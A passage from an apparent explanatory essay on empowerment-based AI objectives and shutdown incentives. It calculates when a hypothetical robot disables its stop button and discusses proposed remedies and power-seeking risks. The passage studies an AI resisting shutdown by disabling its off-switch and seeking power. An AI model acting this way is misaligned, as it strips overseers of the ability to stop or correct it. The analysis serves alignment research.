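- With a working button that she will press with a probability of 1%, it is 0.99/17 + 0.01/4, or 0.061. The robot leaves the button alone.
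- If the probability is 5%, it is 0.95/17 + 0.05/4, or 0.068. The robot disables the button.

The robot therefore leaves the button working only while it expects that she will hardly ever press it. If she had good reason to think the robot was harmful, she would be more likely to press the button, so the robot would be more likely to disable it unless it took her reason into account.

Making the agent assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people's power, could help. Heitzig and Potham suggest this mainly to make people less dependent on the system, but it would also raise the value of a working stop button, because the button would protect people's options if the agent went wrong.

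The incentive also depends on the training method. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower *itself* would be a general power-seeking agent, and say that their own method does not pose this risk. Their assistant learns to imitate selected stretches of text, so nothing in its training rewards it for gaining control later. The methods of Du, Myers, and Heitzig and Potham reward the long-term results of the agent's actions, but the assistants in their experiments had no stop button to disable and little to acquire beyond a key. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how a more capable agent with the same objective would treat a person who tried to switch it off.
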